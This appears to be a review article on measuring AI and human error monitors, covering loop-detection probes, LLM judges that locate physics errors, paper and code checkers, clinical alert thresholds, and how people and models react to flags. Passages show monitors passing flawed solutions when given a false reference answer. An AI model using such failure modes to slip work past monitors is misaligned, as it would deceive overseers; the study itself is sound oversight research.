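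Language models sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat the same text until they reach their length limit. A monitor that reads the response as the model writes it could flag the loop before it starts, giving the operator time to stop or redirect the model. Most tests don't measure timing, so a flag 3,000 tokens into the loop counts as much as one raised just before it starts.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREWARN, a test that takes timing into account. It works for any failure whose first token, called the onset, is known, and it has three steps.

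1. Set the threshold on the validation set. The tester chooses a "false-alarm budget", such as 5%, and takes the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raise any alarm. This is a limit on warning burden, with a whole response as the unit.
2. Run the monitor on the test set with that threshold, and record which tokens it flags and where the first flag falls.
3. Compare the flags with the onset. The main results are the share of failing responses that get any flag, the share of those whose first flag comes before the onset, and the typical distance between the two.

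They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three small open models, keeping all the responses to a prompt in the same part of the data. Roughly 3% to 9% of the test responses looped, depending on the model. The main monitors are probes, which read the model's internal activations, as Obeso and colleagues' detector does. One comparison rule uses only length, and flags only the last token of any response that reaches the limit.

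The table gives some of the results for one model, Apertus, at a budget of 5%. The frozen probe reads the activations that the model produces anyway. The adapted probe needs a second pass through a fine-tuned copy of the model's layers.

| Monitor | AUROC | Looping responses flagged | Of those, flagged before the loop | Median first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only rule | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
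| Random flags | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 after |
| Count of repeated phrases | 0.982 | 93% | 30% | 148 after |
| Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Adapted probe | 0.998 | 100% | 72% | 232 before |

The length-only rule has as good an AUROC as the probes. Every looping response reaches the length limit and hardly any healthy ones do, so length separates them almost perfectly. But the rule is useless as a warning because it flags a response only after the model has finished writing it. Even random token scores reach an AUROC of 0.89 here, because a response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, and a looping response has far more tokens than a typical healthy one and so more chances of a high score.

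AUROC is also a poor guide to choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC on the validation set, and again by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each flagged on the test set. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order. When they instead ranked the probes by the share flagged on the validation set, the correlation with the test ranking was 0.94.

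The probes seem to give real warnings on Apertus. The frozen probe flags 66% of all looping responses in time, compared with about 8% (a quarter of 32%) for random flags. On Mistral, another of the three models, the frozen probe flags only 26% in time. Some of the success on Apertus may come from length, because its loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. A probe could then flag loops early just because its score rises as the response gets longer.

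The probes' actual burden stayed close to the 5% budget on new prompts from the same sources, at between 4.5% and 5.6%. On prompts from two sources not used in training, the burden fell below 1%. The frozen probes for Llama and Mistral also warned in time much less often on these prompts, on 20% and 12% of the looping responses they flagged. Some of this drop may have occurred because the threshold was in effect stricter, rather than because the probes were worse at separating looping responses from others. Choosing a new threshold for these prompts might recover some of the early warnings.

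### Flags in the wrong place

If a monitor flags a long argument without saying which step is wrong, the recipient has to search for it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how well eight language models locate errors. Each model read 237 solutions to hard physics problems, said whether each contained an error, and if so named the first faulty step. Three frontier models had written the solutions and made all the errors themselves. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error.

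DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest catch rate of the eight, 97%, because it flagged nearly everything. Its burden was 92%. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% of the faulty solutions with a burden of 4%.

Benchmark problems come with reference answers, which testers often give to the monitor along with the solution it has to check. Yeadon and colleagues tested monitors with and without the reference answer. The prompt that supplied the answer also included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. These are the averages for the eight monitors.

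| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions flagged | 62% | 84% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 35% | 24% |
| Faulty solutions flagged with the right step named | 26% | 38% |

The monitors improved a lot by the usual measures when they were given the answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions left unflagged, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. (This is Peirce's measure for Finley's tornado forecasts on a different scale.) The monitors improved much less at naming the step that contained the error. When they flagged a faulty solution, they named the right step about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it, so most of the extra correct locations came from flagging more faulty solutions.

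Having the reference answer seems to have helped the monitors mainly with checking final answers. Their catch rate rose by 30 points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, it fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3, so there is no evidence that the reference answer helped there. A rule that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference has a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which is higher than the monitors' average, although the rule doesn't check the reasoning and so misses all 24 of those solutions.

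A further experiment supports this explanation because it changed only the answer that the monitors saw. The researchers gave seven of the monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was correct. The flagging rate was 66 points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Monitors had found the exact faulty step without help in 177 cases, but they passed the solution in 98 of those cases when told that the wrong answer was correct.

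Conversely, when the monitor was given 50 sound solutions and a false reference answer, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor placed the error at a step in the middle of the argument, so a reader would think it had found a flaw in the physics.

The 24 solutions are a small sample, and most of their errors did little harm. The argument for the answer failed in only two. The errors in the others included slips that the model later repaired and false remarks on side issues. A user who only wants correct answers might not mind if a monitor missed these. But a monitor in use normally has no reference answer, so a benchmark that supplies one can greatly overstate the catch rate in use.

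### Planted errors and natural ones

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. One model lists possible mistakes and another removes those it judges to be false alarms. The paper reports a precision of 83.2% and a catch rate of 60.0%.

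The precision and catch rate come from different papers and different kinds of mistake, so they don't describe a single operating point. To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake and divided them among themselves to check every flag. They judged 263 of the 316 flags correct, and these were all mistakes in the original papers. To measure the catch rate, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, six to a copy, and ran the checker three times on each copy. They counted only the planted mistakes.

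The two figures can be combined to estimate the total number of mistakes in the 60 papers only if the checker catches natural mistakes as often as planted ones. In that case the total would be about 440, since 263 is 60% of 438. There is no particular reason to expect equal catch rates, and the rate varied even among the planted mistakes, from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical ones. The precision might not hold for other papers either, because only about a quarter to a third of papers had a flag serious enough to qualify for the sample. To measure both rates on the same papers, experts would have to read some of them in full without seeing the flags, as Lin and colleagues' experts did with peer reviews.

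An older OpenAI project gives some idea of how planted and natural errors differ. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, on bugs that contractors had planted in ChatGPT's code and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers asked the contractors to plant bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. Not surprisingly, the planted bugs were harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own, and they were also more severe.

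The natural bugs were easier partly because a contractor had already noticed each one when rating ChatGPT's answers, so the test left out bugs that people tend to miss. A catch rate measured on known natural errors can therefore be too high, while one measured on deliberately difficult planted errors can be too low.

Training on planted errors can make the difference larger. One version of CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, so a test with only planted bugs would have exaggerated that advantage.

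CriticGPT was also an early monitor with an adjustable trade-off. It searched through 28 possible critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score, which was the critique's predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so the bonus worked like a threshold. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would best help people rate code for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

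### Tests in which most outputs are wrong

A monitor can have high precision simply because most of the outputs in the test are wrong. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, a monitor that predicts while an AI agent is working whether the run will fail. It maps the types of action the agent takes and flags the run when the agent keeps going back to the same few types. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%.

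Of the 400 runs in the test set, 337 failed, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of 84.3%. The monitor's precision was only 1.02 times as high. The reported rates imply that it flagged 53 of the 63 successful runs, a burden of about 84%. The monitor flags a run about a third of the way through, on average, and Cho and colleagues suggest that stopping flagged runs early would save a lot of computing. At this operating point, it would also stop most of the runs that were going to succeed.

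The F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, has the same problem. The monitor's F1 on these runs is 0.904, but flagging every run would score 0.914. On another dataset, SWE-smith, the monitor flagged every run and had a precision of 16%, because only 16% of those runs failed. It was barely more selective on SWE-agent, so the difference between its 86% precision there and 16% on SWE-smith comes almost entirely from the difference in failure rates.

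Cho and colleagues compare their monitor with flagging everything, but they also use its F1 scores to argue that it works on two of their four datasets. The evidence is better for one of these, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, where precision was 1.27 times what random flags would give. On the last dataset, which consists of retail tasks, precision was slightly worse than random, at 0.95 times.

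The monitor looks more useful at stricter thresholds. The table adds the burden implied by the published SWE-agent figures, and the precision that the same catch rate and burden would give if only 10% of runs failed. The first row shows the full monitor, and the other rows show only the rule that measures how repetitive the agent's actions are.

| Operating point | Catch rate | Burden | Precision in the test | Precision if 10% of runs failed |
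|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 95.5% | 84% | 85.9% | 11% |
| Repetition above 0.750 | 85.2% | 71% | 86.4% | 12% |
| Above 0.842 | 65.3% | 37% | 90.5% | 17% |
| Above 0.917 | 38.9% | 10% | 95.6% | 31% |
| Above 0.957 | 11.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.917, the monitor catches 39% of failures and flags 10% of successes, so it tells them apart to some extent. This is hard to see from the test's precision figures, which rise only from 86% to 96% while the share of successes flagged falls from 84% to 10%.

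The last row is uncertain because 63 successful runs are too few to measure a low burden well. Finding no false flags among them is compatible with a true burden of up to about 5%. With a burden of 5% and a failure rate of 10%, precision would be 20% instead of 100%. A test set with mostly errors is good for measuring the catch rate, but anyone who plans to use the monitor where errors are rare needs many more correct outputs to measure the burden.

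### Counting windows, episodes or patients

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) used past records from a Boston hospital to test a system that estimates, every five minutes, the chance that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Like NEWS2, the system predicts a bad event rather than an error. In the table, a window is one five-minute period, and the catch rate by window covers only the windows that preceded a deterioration.

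| | Threshold 0.72 | Threshold 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, by window | 4.3% | 91.0% |
| Catch rate, by patient stay | 12.9% | 99.0% |
| Alerts per patient per day, one for each flagged window | 0.14 | 21.20 |
| Alerts per patient per day, grouped by episode | 0.06 | 2.11 |

The threshold of 0.72 was a fixed setting in the software that nobody had fitted to data. Only 4.4% of windows came before a deterioration, so an accurate estimate of the risk almost never reached 72%. The choice is odd because, under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.72 on calibrated scores makes sense only if a false alert does more than twice as much harm as a catch does good. The scores ranked patients fairly well (an AUROC of 0.816) and were well calibrated, so checking either of these wouldn't have revealed the problem. As Boulanger points out, a hospital that copied the setting would have a system that rarely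 alerts, and staff might not notice that anything was wrong.

The lower threshold catches far more, but it produces 21 alerts per patient per day, which is a lot. Grouping alerts from the same episode cuts this to about two, because staff receive one message instead of ten. The monitor is no better at telling patients apart, since its scores and threshold haven't changed. Boulanger warns that a catch rate and an alert count can't be interpreted together unless they come from the same threshold and the same unit. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise the 99% catch rate from one column beside the 0.06 alerts from the other.

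The 99% catch rate can mislead even with the right alert count beside it, because a stay counts as caught if the system flags any of its windows. At this threshold the system flagged about 60% of all windows, so it probably flagged most uneventful stays at least once too. A catch rate by stay should be reported with a burden by stay, which is the share of uneventful stays that had any alert.

Precision also depends on the unit. At nearly the same threshold, 8% of flagged windows came before a deterioration. The precision of grouped alerts could be higher or lower, depending on whether false flags cluster together more than correct ones. The base rates also differ: deterioration followed 4.4% of windows but occurred in 23.4% of stays. Anyone who calculates precision or a threshold from a base rate needs the rate for the unit that the monitor flags.

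Counting windows can also make results look more certain than they are. One of the test sets had 435,307 windows, but they came from only 5,049 patients, and windows from the same patient are very similar. Treating each window as independent gave a 95% confidence interval for AUROC of 0.813 to 0.819. Resampling whole patients gave an interval of 0.805 to 0.828, nearly four times as wide. The same problem arises with ten answers to one prompt or several bugs in one program. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each physics question, so they resampled whole questions.

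### Labellers who disagree

All of these rates treat the labels as the truth, but labellers often disagree, and they disagree more as the question gets more specific. For the physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label about three-quarters of the set, and separately had two language models debate all of it. Among the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6%, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. In a pilot with six of the physicists, pairs agreed with each other on the exact step 43% of the time.

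The labellers' own disagreement makes the monitors' results on location look less bad. The monitors named the reference step in a little over 40% of the faulty solutions they flagged, while the two sets of labellers, who presumably took more care, chose the same step in about half. Some of the monitors' apparent mistakes must be cases where more than one step could reasonably count as the first error. On the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, the monitors named the right step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it, compared with 26% and 38% on all the faulty solutions. So uncertain labels lower the scores a good deal, but they don't explain why the answer helps.

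Timing and severity are also difficult to label. In the PREWARN study, human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the responses that a language model had labelled as loops, but kept the model's starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases. Placing the start of a loop later would make every flag look earlier relative to it. With the paper checker, the AI marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86. Only 62 were on both lists, so a catch rate for serious mistakes would depend on which list the tester used.

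Wrong labels distort the measured catch rate more as errors become rarer. Suppose a labeller spots 90% of wrong outputs and mistakenly marks 2% of correct ones as wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the labeller marks 108 as wrong, of which 90 really are. A perfect monitor flags the 100 real errors and matches 90 of the 108 labels, so its measured catch rate is 83%. If only 10 outputs are wrong, the labeller marks about 29 as wrong, of which 9 really are, and the monitor's measured catch rate falls to 31%. Obeso and colleagues' labelling model made more mistakes of both kinds than this imaginary labeller.

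Planted errors make labelling more reliable because the tester knows where they are. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular planted bug than about whether it was thorough or nitpicking. When raters compared two critiques of ChatGPT's ordinary poor answers, with no known bug to look for, they often disagreed about which was better. Natural errors are more realistic but harder to label, so testing on both kinds and reporting the results separately is better than relying on either.

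Reference answers can be wrong, so they can't settle every disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions from the benchmark they used and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16. They corrected or dropped those questions, but a tester who had trusted the official answers would have penalised monitors for correct judgements on them.

Random labelling mistakes lower the scores of all good monitors, but they often leave the ranking about the same. Mistakes shared by the labeller and a monitor are more harmful, because the monitor gets credit for them. If a language model supplies the labels, a monitor built on the same model may score too well. Yeadon and colleagues therefore excluded GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models that had debated the labels, from the monitors they tested.

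## Experiments on how people and models respond to warnings

A benchmark measures which outputs a monitor flags, but flagging an error leads to a correction only if the recipient acts on the flag. Two monitors with the same catch rate and warning burden can therefore differ in usefulness, and a monitor that catches more errors can even lead to fewer corrections.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of the people they tested answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none.

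Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers them all is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The table applies matching to operating points A and B from the theory section, for 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong.

| | A (catch rate 80%, burden 5%) | B (catch rate 95%, burden 20%) |
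|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 64% | 35% |
| Real errors the recipient acts on | 51 | 33 |
| False flags the recipient acts on | 29 | 62 |

B catches more errors, but a recipient who matches fixes fewer errors with B and does more needless work. This example is pessimistic, because most recipients can look at the flagged output and judge for themselves. But checking takes time, and people have less reason to hurry when few warnings are true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), a paper on precision and response time, points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision.

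### Acting on flags and trusting silence

Psychologists call acting on a flag compliance and leaving an unflagged output alone reliance, a distinction that comes from Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Precision should determine how readily people act on flags. How much they trust unflagged outputs should depend on the share of those outputs that are correct, which is 98% at point A when one output in ten is wrong.

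Meyer's participants only partly behaved this way. They adjusted somewhat to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article the next year, tested how each kind of monitor mistake affects the two decisions. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials.

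One group had no help with the gauge, and a second had an aid that always sounded an alarm at the right time. The other two groups had aids that were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One of these aids caught every failure but also sounded a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. These two aids have the same accuracy and the same separation (d′), but opposite thresholds.

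| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's catch rate | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Aid's burden | – | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Students' own d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report it after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they read the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid gave no false alarms responded to true ones as quickly as those with the perfect aid, however many failures their aid missed.

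Students trusted the aid's silence less when it was prone to missing failures. They watched the gauge themselves and found 95% of the failures the aid missed, but they also reported a failure in 18% of the trials that had none. Overall, the published rates imply that these students caught about 96% of failures with a burden of 18%, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid caught 93% with a burden of 30%.

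More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced students' trust in the aid when it was silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But they controlled the drifting target worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where nothing was wrong and the aid stayed silent. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the aid is generally bad. A simpler explanation is that frequent alarms distracted these students, who heard one in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 8 trials for the group with the miss-prone aid.

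Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had found a clearer division between the effects of misses and false alerts by tracking people's eyes while they flew a simulated drone. Misses drew their eyes away from the ground they were supposed to be searching, and false alerts made them slower to look at the gauges after an alert. So there is good evidence that false flags mainly weaken people's response to flags, and that missed errors mainly reduce their trust in the monitor when it raises no flag. It is less certain how much false flags also reduce that trust.

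Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their results support this for the gauge task. On the joystick task, the average error was larger with false alarms (243) than with misses (182), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison involved only 15 students. A burden of 80% is also extreme.

An aid with a less lopsided mix of false alarms and misses gave a different result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. An aid with four false alarms for every miss led to better accuracy and tracking than one with equal numbers of each. Wickens and Colcombe therefore see a case for accepting more false alarms. The two studies are compatible if false alarms do little harm until there are very many of them.

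### The 70% figure

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which an unreliable aid becomes worse than no aid. They collected 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people on average did worse with the aid than alone.

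Later work is consistent with a crossover in that region. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and the 85% and 96% aids improved their ability to tell signals from noise. But people in such studies usually fall well short of the best performance the aid makes possible.

The 70% figure is an average rather than a limit, since reliability explained only 41% of the variation between results. The kind of mistake an aid makes also matters. Of the students using Dixon's two 60%-reliable aids, those with the miss-prone aid did about as well on the gauge as students with no aid, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid did much worse.

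The 70% figure also can't serve as a minimum for precision. Reliability in these studies means accuracy, which can be high even for a useless monitor when errors are rare. The lowest acceptable precision depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false warning. The figure is most useful for tasks like those in the studies, where signals are common and people can do reasonably well without an aid.

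### Flags on a language model's answers

A flag on a language model's answer can help only if it lowers readers' trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

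One group saw the advice as it was. For another, red or pink shading marked the words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group saw the same sentence after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. (A fourth got advice that left out the final answer.)

On the logic questions, shading made people better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop could have been chance, and the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice didn't improve significantly. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either their first answer or the advice was right, so a good flag had plenty of room to help.

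The fixed reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance, and only on the logic questions. Because it appeared on right and wrong answers alike, it can only have worked by making people think harder about all of them. Researchers who compare a monitor's flags only with no flags could therefore credit the monitor with an improvement that any warning would have produced. Showing a third group the same number of flags on randomly chosen outputs would separate the effect of which outputs are flagged from the effect of being warned.

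More specific warnings may do better than shading. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) compared tailored warnings, a standard warning and no warning on answers with varying amounts of made-up material. People who saw the tailored warnings were the most accurate. They were right 89% of the time when there was a little made-up material and 81% when there was a lot. They also trusted the model more than the other groups did.

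However, detailed flags can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before deciding. Some saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three kinds.

| What participants saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
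|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the model |
| A score for each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on individual words | More agreement with the model |

None of the three reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words may have increased agreement because most words were left unshaded and people took those to be safe. But the shading measured how predictable each word was, not whether the claim was true, and a model can make a false statement in predictable words. The scores for reasoning steps seem to have replaced some of the checking that they were meant to encourage.

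The three kinds of score also came from different methods, so some of the difference may be due to how good each score was rather than how finely it divided the answer.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people. It varied whether a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine was correct and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a source or nothing. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A flag may therefore do little for a product's reputation among users who later learn whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have changed what people did.

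Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. The interviewees found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, whereas they considered high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure, and one said they would "probably not use AI again" because of it.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) used a detector meant to remind people when an AI agent was about to disclose something they had marked as sensitive. The 56 people whose disclosures it missed rated their trust 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 92 whose disclosures it caught. Which group people ended up in depended on chance and on their own messages, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Only three people got an unnecessary reminder, too few to compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from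 missed disclosures.

These results and those of Dixon and colleagues, who found false alarms worse than misses, can both be true. The students in that experiment heard dozens of false alarms while busy with another task, whereas the interviewees imagined a single one. People can reasonably resent a missed error more than a false flag and still perform worse when false flags are constant.

### When the recipient is a model

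A monitor can also send its flags to the model whose work it checks, which then continues or revises. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured how flags affect four small open models as they solve mathematics problems step by step. The models had to state their confidence after each step, but their stated confidence was useless as an internal monitor. It still averaged between 95% and 99.9% at their first error, and among steps with the same number, it distinguished faulty steps from sound ones hardly better than chance.

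Theron then used the confidence statements to deliver flags from outside:

1. Collect solutions to problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and have Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each faulty one.
2. Cut the solution off just after that step, and replace the model's stated confidence with either 10% (a flag) or 95% (no flag).
3. Let the model continue eight times from each version, and count how often it reaches the right answer.
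4. Do the same after sound steps at similar depths, to measure the damage from false flags.

Theron ran everything with two prompts, one of which also told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%. In the table, the gain is the rise in correct answers, in percentage points, from flagging a faulty step. The loss is the drop in correct answers from flagging a sound step. Break-even precision is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This is the earlier cost rule, with solved problems in place of minutes.

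| Model | Told to re-examine? | Gain on faulty steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

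When told to re-examine, Llama and Qwen gain about the same from a correct flag, but Llama needs twice the precision because it loses four times as much from a false one. Llama reconsidered its work in about 92% of continuations after a flag, whether or not the step was sound. Qwen also reconsidered sound and faulty steps at nearly the same rate, but in less than half of cases. If reconsidering accounts for the whole loss from false flags, Llama lost a correct answer about one in four times it reconsidered, and Qwen about one in seven.

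Mistral's figures are high for a different reason. It rarely repairs an error after a flag. Phi-4 is good at repairs, but its 20.5% is the least certain figure in the table because it is based on only 18 sound solutions, and the loss of 9.1 points could be due to chance.

The instruction to re-examine increased both gains and losses for Llama, so its break-even precision hardly changed. For Qwen, the gain more than doubled while the loss rose much less, so the instruction made Qwen more tolerant of false flags.

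These differences are large enough to reverse a decision about a monitor. Suppose that the monitor checks one step in each of 1,000 solutions, that 100 of those steps are faulty, and that both models have the instruction to re-examine. At point A, the flags would give Llama about 2 more correct answers and Qwen about 9 more. At point B, they would give Llama about 26 fewer and Qwen about 4 more. Qwen would do better at A than at B because only 10% of the flags that B adds are right.

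The exact figures depend on the baseline. Theron measures gains against a stated confidence of 95%, but a model without a flag would see its own stated confidence. Measured against that, Qwen's gain with the instruction falls from 15.0 to 11.8 points, and its break-even precision rises to about 33% if the loss stays the same.

The wording of the flag also matters. Without the instruction to re-examine, Llama reached the right answer in 20.8% of faulty solutions with a 10% confidence tag and in 35.2% with a sentence stating that the step contained an error. Theron didn't test that sentence on sound steps, so its break-even precision is unknown.

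If a monitor with a burden of 5% checks every step, a solution with five sound steps has a 77% chance of avoiding a false flag. Theron treats the remaining 23% as a fall in correct answers, which is too pessimistic because most solutions still reach the correct answer after a false flag. For Llama with the instruction, a false flag lowers accuracy by 22.8 points, so false flags in 23% of solutions would lower overall accuracy by about 5 points.

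All four models are small and well behind current ones, and Theron warns that the results may not apply to larger models or those trained to reason at length. But the method is easy to apply to other models. Anyone who plans to give flags to a model can place some on work known to be sound and some on work known to be faulty, then calculate how precise the flags must be for that model.

### Short tasks with frequent errors

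Experimenters make errors common because otherwise they would need far more trials. The gauge failed in half of Dixon's trials, and half of the medical answers and about half of the advice on the logic questions were wrong. If 1% of answers were wrong, a participant who read eight of them would have a 92% chance of seeing no error at all, and would have to read about 400 to see four. A general reminder to check everything is useful when half the answers are wrong, but at a 1% error rate nearly every check would find nothing.

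Precision also falls when errors are rare, so recipients would get used to false flags. With probability matching, they would then ignore most flags, including most of the correct ones.

The length of an experiment is just as important. The median participant in Bo's experiment finished in under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to work best on new users and in short sessions, because people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. Dixon's students worked for 40 minutes, long enough to encounter many false alarms but too short to show habits that develop over months.

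Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance which kind of mistake the aid would make, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response was right. A programmer who dismisses a correct flag, by contrast, may not find out until the program fails months later, and may never connect the failure to the flag. Without such feedback, people could keep trusting a poor monitor for a long time, or keep ignoring one that has improved.

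## Records of monitors in use: code review, hospitals and public warnings

In daily use, a monitor operates at the real error rate, and the people who receive its flags have deadlines, habits and months of experience with them. Researchers can therefore use records from companies, hospitals and weather services to answer questions that they can't answer with a forty-minute experiment. The main weakness of these records is that they usually cover only the flags, so a typical record allows a rough estimate of precision but not of the catch rate.

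### A code reviewer set for precision

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for OpenAI's code reviewer in return for higher precision, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance from the automated checks that grade a model's code during training. Those checks can use extra information about the task to test whether the code follows its instructions. A reviewer in use has to guess what the programmer meant, because real projects have incomplete specifications and changing conventions. The researchers also advise against using one checker for both jobs, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates its users.

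The reviewer gained some of its precision without lowering its catch rate. Most earlier reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, so its separation improved. Developers elsewhere also report that AI reviewers need more context. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of respondents linked incorrect AI comments to the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge, and 28% to its lack of code or documentation from outside the proposed change.

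OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes that people wrote.

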